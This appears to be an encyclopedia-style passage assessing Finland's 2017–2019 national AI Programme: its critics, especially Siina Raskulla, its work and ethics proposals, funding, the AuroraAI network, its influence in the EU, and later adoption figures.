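Researchers and industry welcomed the AI Programme mostly by joining it. More than 100 organisations took part in its company ecosystems, and the association Technology Industries of Finland agreed to run its AI accelerator. Some supporters had helped write the proposals or stood to receive funding, so their approval is weak evidence that the plan was good.

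Computer Weekly presented the plan favourably to foreign readers, but thought that Finland and its Nordic neighbours faced "an uphill battle" for a leading position even in specialised fields of AI. It based this on the AI patents filed in the United States and China in 2017. Patents measure invention, however, and Lintilä wanted Finland to lead in applying AI, which can be done without patenting anything, as when a crane maker buys an AI tool and uses it well. The patent figures are stronger evidence against Sipilä's earlier hope of world leadership in AI than against the programme Lintilä launched.

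Some accounts call Finland the first EU country with a national AI strategy, though the steering group's final report put it only "among the first EU countries". The report named France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany as the others with dedicated strategies by early 2019, and all four published theirs in 2018. Finland was therefore probably first if the October 2017 report counts as a national strategy. The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats it as one. The October report may not qualify, however, because it contained a steering group's proposals, including requests for money that the government had not yet granted.

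### Raskulla's critique

The most thorough criticism came from Siina Raskulla, a university teacher of administrative science at Tampere. In the journal *Politiikka* in 2019, Raskulla compared the programme's reports with documents from the EU, the United Nations and the engineering association IEEE. She used four scales, on which a programme can stand anywhere between the two ends:

- **Human-centred or economy-centred:** is the economy one part of society among others, or the main concern?
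- **Social or liberal:** does the programme stress social and economic rights, or individual rights such as privacy?
- **Holistic or atomistic:** does it treat people as whole persons with social ties, or as separate economic actors?
- **Global or local:** does it consider AI's effects around the world, or mainly at home?

Raskulla placed the final report towards the economy-centred, liberal, atomistic and local ends of the scales. Its emphasis on competitiveness matched that of the European Commission's AI programme, but she found the report very economy-centred compared with the UN and IEEE documents. She suggested that a programme near the middle of the scales might be more ethically sustainable, because it would probably take account of people's different values.

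By 2019 the steering group was calling its approach human-centred. Raskulla argued that the group used "human-centred" almost as a synonym for "customer-oriented", and that citizens appeared mainly as customers, workers and entrepreneurs. Customers can expect good service, privacy and a choice of providers, but it remained unclear whether everyone would have equal access to the services. She found no concrete measures for weaker groups who might not manage to be active, well-informed users.

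Raskulla also objected to companies' leading role in ethics. The steering group relied on voluntary measures, such as the ethics challenge and industry self-regulation, and presented ethics as a source of competitiveness. She asked which would give way if ethics and competitiveness conflicted. She thought that public authorities had not taken part in steering the technology, and that one ministry's remit should not determine Finland's future with AI.

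In her view, AI looked more like a new Nokia than the "new electricity" of the programme's motto. The plan centred on companies, and citizens would benefit indirectly through growth, more efficient administration and better services.

Raskulla worked from published documents and gave no exact rule for placing a programme on a scale, so another reader might place this one differently. An economic ministry could also be expected to write an economic programme. But six of the steering group's ten members came from business or investment, which fits her description.

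One trial that the steering group praised shows why her concern about weaker groups matters. In 2017 and 2018 the City of Espoo and the IT company Tieto, whose Kimmo Alkio chaired the programme's data sub-group, combined the records of 520,000 people who had used the city's services over 15 years. They encrypted names, addresses and identity codes. They used 280 factors to build a model that estimated how likely a person was to become a client of child protection services within five years.

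The steering group called the results encouraging and explained that none of the factors was a risk by itself. In its account of the trial, it gave no error rate. Nor did it discuss what should happen to a family that the model flagged by mistake, though a family cannot ignore a child protection office as easily as a shopper can ignore a bad recommendation.

### Work, ethics and security after 2017

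The programme's approach to society broadened after October 2017, as Raskulla acknowledged. The steering group added three key actions to the original eight: preparing for changes in work, steering AI in a "trust-based, human-centred direction", and preparing for security challenges.

Osmo Soininvaara's sub-group supplied much of the programme's thinking on work and ethics. Koski and Husso (2018) edited its chapters, which were published in June 2018 as *Tekoälyajan työ* ("Work in the age of AI"). Members from the main union confederations and employers' organisations took part as individual experts. A recommendation needed only a majority, so the report does not prove that unions and employers agreed.

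The sub-group expected AI to destroy fewer jobs in Finland than in many other countries. It cited an estimate from an unpublished working paper that about 9 percent of Finnish jobs in 2015 consisted of easily automated routine tasks, compared with about 30 percent in Germany. McKinsey had estimated that AI would eliminate about 15 percent of Finnish jobs by 2030. Soininvaara pointed out that Finland had lost jobs faster than that in earlier decades. But people had then usually moved to better-paid work, while many who lost their occupation to AI might have to accept lower pay.

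Education was the main remedy. McKinsey expected the highly educated share of the workforce to rise from 44 percent in 2016 to about 51 percent in 2030, but Finns' level of education had stopped rising in the 1990s. The sub-group therefore proposed a skills account or voucher that everyone of working age, including the unemployed and self-employed, could use to buy training. The state, employers and employees would share the cost.

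An account of this kind gives individuals more say over their training. Employers have reason to pay for skills the company needs, but less reason to pay for skills that would help an employee find work elsewhere. By 2019 the steering group had weakened the proposal to a recommendation that Finland explore the idea. The European Commission nevertheless reported that such an account "will be created".

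The ethics chapter went further than the October 2017 report by applying the principles of transparency, accountability and wide social benefit to working life. According to the chapter, employees should know what data their employer collects for decisions made with AI, and what the algorithms are meant to achieve. The more a decision affects safety, and the harder it is to trace the reasons for it, the more reluctant people should be to let a machine make it alone. A human should always bear final legal and moral responsibility.

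They also argued that when a state spends public money on promoting AI, society in fairness owes special support to the people who lose their jobs, because those people have helped to pay for the change through their taxes. They otherwise accepted the regular loss of jobs in market economies as normal.

Koski and Husso also published a response to the kind of objection that Raskulla raised a year later. The sub-group wrote that ordinary citizens should help define a good AI society, rather than leaving it to companies, experts and politicians. It proposed a parliamentary group to follow AI trials and assess who is liable when a machine makes a decision by itself. It was willing to consider prohibitions, for example on part of a platform's algorithm that treated people working through the platform unreasonably, but it generally preferred to change the law only after people had some experience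 of a technology.

In its final recommendations, the steering group proposed a national council on the ethics of technology instead of the parliamentary group. The council's key task would be to promote AI in a way that increased Finland's competitiveness and respected human rights. The steering group admitted that the debate on ethics was "very expert-centric" and wanted civil society to take a larger part. Raskulla's criticism therefore applies better to the final report than to the work of Soininvaara's sub-group.

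The steering group divided security risks into malicious use of AI, attacks on AI systems and mistakes made by AI. It mentioned attempts to influence voters, successful attacks on software that reads traffic signs, and systems that learn from biased data. It also warned of autonomous weapons, and of social unrest if AI caused unemployment. It asked for research and for tools to test, audit and protect AI systems, but most of its other measures concerned cybersecurity skills and the growth of security companies. Soininvaara's sub-group had written that general AI close to the human level was not in sight even in the medium term, and neither group proposed how to deal with such AI.

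### What happened to the proposals

The steering group listed many achievements in its final report, but explained that some were already under way independently of the programme. For example, Aalto University and the University of Helsinki had decided to found the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) before Lintilä appointed the steering group. VTT joined them, and the centre began work at the beginning of 2019.

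The programme supported the creation of the FCAI, and the Academy of Finland, the state's research funder, granted the centre €8.3 million for 2019 to 2022. The steering group expected money from the host organisations and partners to bring the total to €250 million over eight years, but it described the Academy's share as "far from sufficient in international competition".

In a government-funded survey from January 2019, *Tekoälyn kokonaiskuva ja kansallinen osaamiskartoitus*, Ailisto, Neuvonen and colleagues (2019) ranked Finland's AI research at the end of the programme 17th in quality, between South Korea and Austria. Finland produced about 0.5 percent of the world's AI publications, roughly seven times its share of the world's population. Among the ten fields they compared, Finnish research was strongest in the ethics and regulation of AI. They judged expertise in companies to be good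 but found that AI was not yet widely used.

The best-known result is Elements of AI, a free online course by the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor. More than 100,000 people took it within a few months, a large audience for a country of 5.5 million, and its creators added English and Swedish versions. The course served the aim of giving ordinary people a basic understanding of AI, but as an introduction it could not replace the longer retraining that McKinsey thought a million Finns might need.

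The accelerator started in August 2018, some months later than planned. Each six-month round brought together suppliers, start-ups, researchers and companies that wanted to use AI. In the first round, the telecommunications operator Elisa, the media company Alma Media and the retailer S Group worked with four suppliers on speech technology for Finnish. The steering group had learned that Finnish organisations ran many small AI experiments but had trouble turning them into everyday tools. It thought the accelerator helped with this, but could not by itself meet the needs of the whole business sector.

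Companies in the 15 ecosystems, which covered fields such as health care, energy and autonomous shipping, had a similar problem. They could get the technology easily enough, but lacked specialists and often did not understand what AI could do for their business. Managers at public hospitals measured the hospitals' performance by patient work, so time that a doctor spent developing an AI tool did not count. Procurement law could also oblige a hospital to put a jointly developed product out to tender, and the hospital risked having to pay again for something it had helped to make.

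### Money

Business Finland's AI Business programme, which began in early 2018, was the main source of new funding for companies. Computer Weekly put the amount available at about €200 million. The official figures in the final report total €160 million, made up of €100 million in funding over four years and €60 million in capital loans over the first two. DG Trésor gave the same total.

In 2018 the programme spent €34 million of public money on 115 projects, more than any other Business Finland programme that year. Five platform companies received loans for "growth engines", ventures that each aimed to bring Finland more than €1 billion in new business, exports or investment. The steering group had not yet reported any results against these targets.

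The list of investments in the steering group's final report includes neither of the permanent €100 million increases the group had requested in 2017. AI Business had €100 million over four years, or €25 million a year, a quarter of what the first request alone would have provided. Vake, a new state development company, was prepared to invest up to €100 million a year in AI from 2019 if it found suitable projects.

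The group itself thought Finland could make globally significant investments if it chose strategic areas, but found that existing investments were small by world standards, fragmented and hard to combine. It had made much the same complaint in October 2017.

### AuroraAI and public data

The Aurora assistant became AuroraAI, a planned network through which the digital services of authorities, companies and associations could work together. The Ministry of Finance prepared it from September 2018 to February 2019, after the government had set aside €1 million for planning and pilots. The pilots covered three life situations: moving to a place of study, getting into work by developing one's skills, and changes in family relationships. People in these situations often need services from several offices, and AuroraAI was meant to connect those services so that people did not have to find each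 one separately.

The developers built a first trial version of the network, but data protection law made it difficult to use personal data as they wanted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people move their data from one organisation to another if the first collected it with their consent or under a contract. Authorities collect much of their data because the law requires it, and the steering group concluded that a citizen's consent was not enough to let them pass this data on. The group proposed a "sandbox", a restricted trial with volunteers, in which officials could test new services and prepare changes to the law.

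This position was more cautious than that of the October 2017 report, in which the group had wanted a legal framework for data that did not put data protection first. The Ministry of Finance then ran AuroraAI as a full programme until 2022. The final report came too early to show whether the network improved services.

### Influence in the EU

Finland had more visible success with its aim of influencing European policy. In October 2018 Lintilä's ministry and the European Commission held an AI conference in Finland, with political leaders from 22 countries. Ala-Pietilä became chairman of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019.

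The guidelines were voluntary but based on fundamental rights. Raskulla lists their four principles as respect for individual freedom, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and notes their attention to children, disabled people and others at a disadvantage. The group Ala-Pietilä chaired thus put more weight on protecting people than his Finnish programme had. His position gave a Finn a prominent part in the European debate, but it does not show how much of the guidelines came from Finland.

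### Companies' use of AI today

In Eurostat's 2025 survey, about 38 percent of Finnish companies with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 20 percent in the EU as a whole. Only Denmark had a higher share, at 42 percent, and Sweden was third with 35 percent. At least by this measure, Finland has come close to Lintilä's goal of being the best at applying AI within the EU.

These figures don't measure how much the AI Programme contributed. Finland already had a highly digital economy in 2017, and its companies might have adopted AI early without a national programme. Generative AI reached the general public more than three years after the programme closed and gave companies across Europe tools they could use with little preparation. Denmark now leads, although in early 2019 the steering group counted it among the countries that had only included AI in a broader digital strategy.

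There is also no good baseline for comparison, because Etlatieto's researchers based their 2017 count on a search of company documents, while Eurostat surveys companies. Eurostat's headline figure also gives the same weight to a company that uses one AI tool for marketing as to one that has reorganised its factory around AI. To estimate the effect of the AI Business funding, for instance, researchers would need to compare the companies that received it with similar companies that were turned down.
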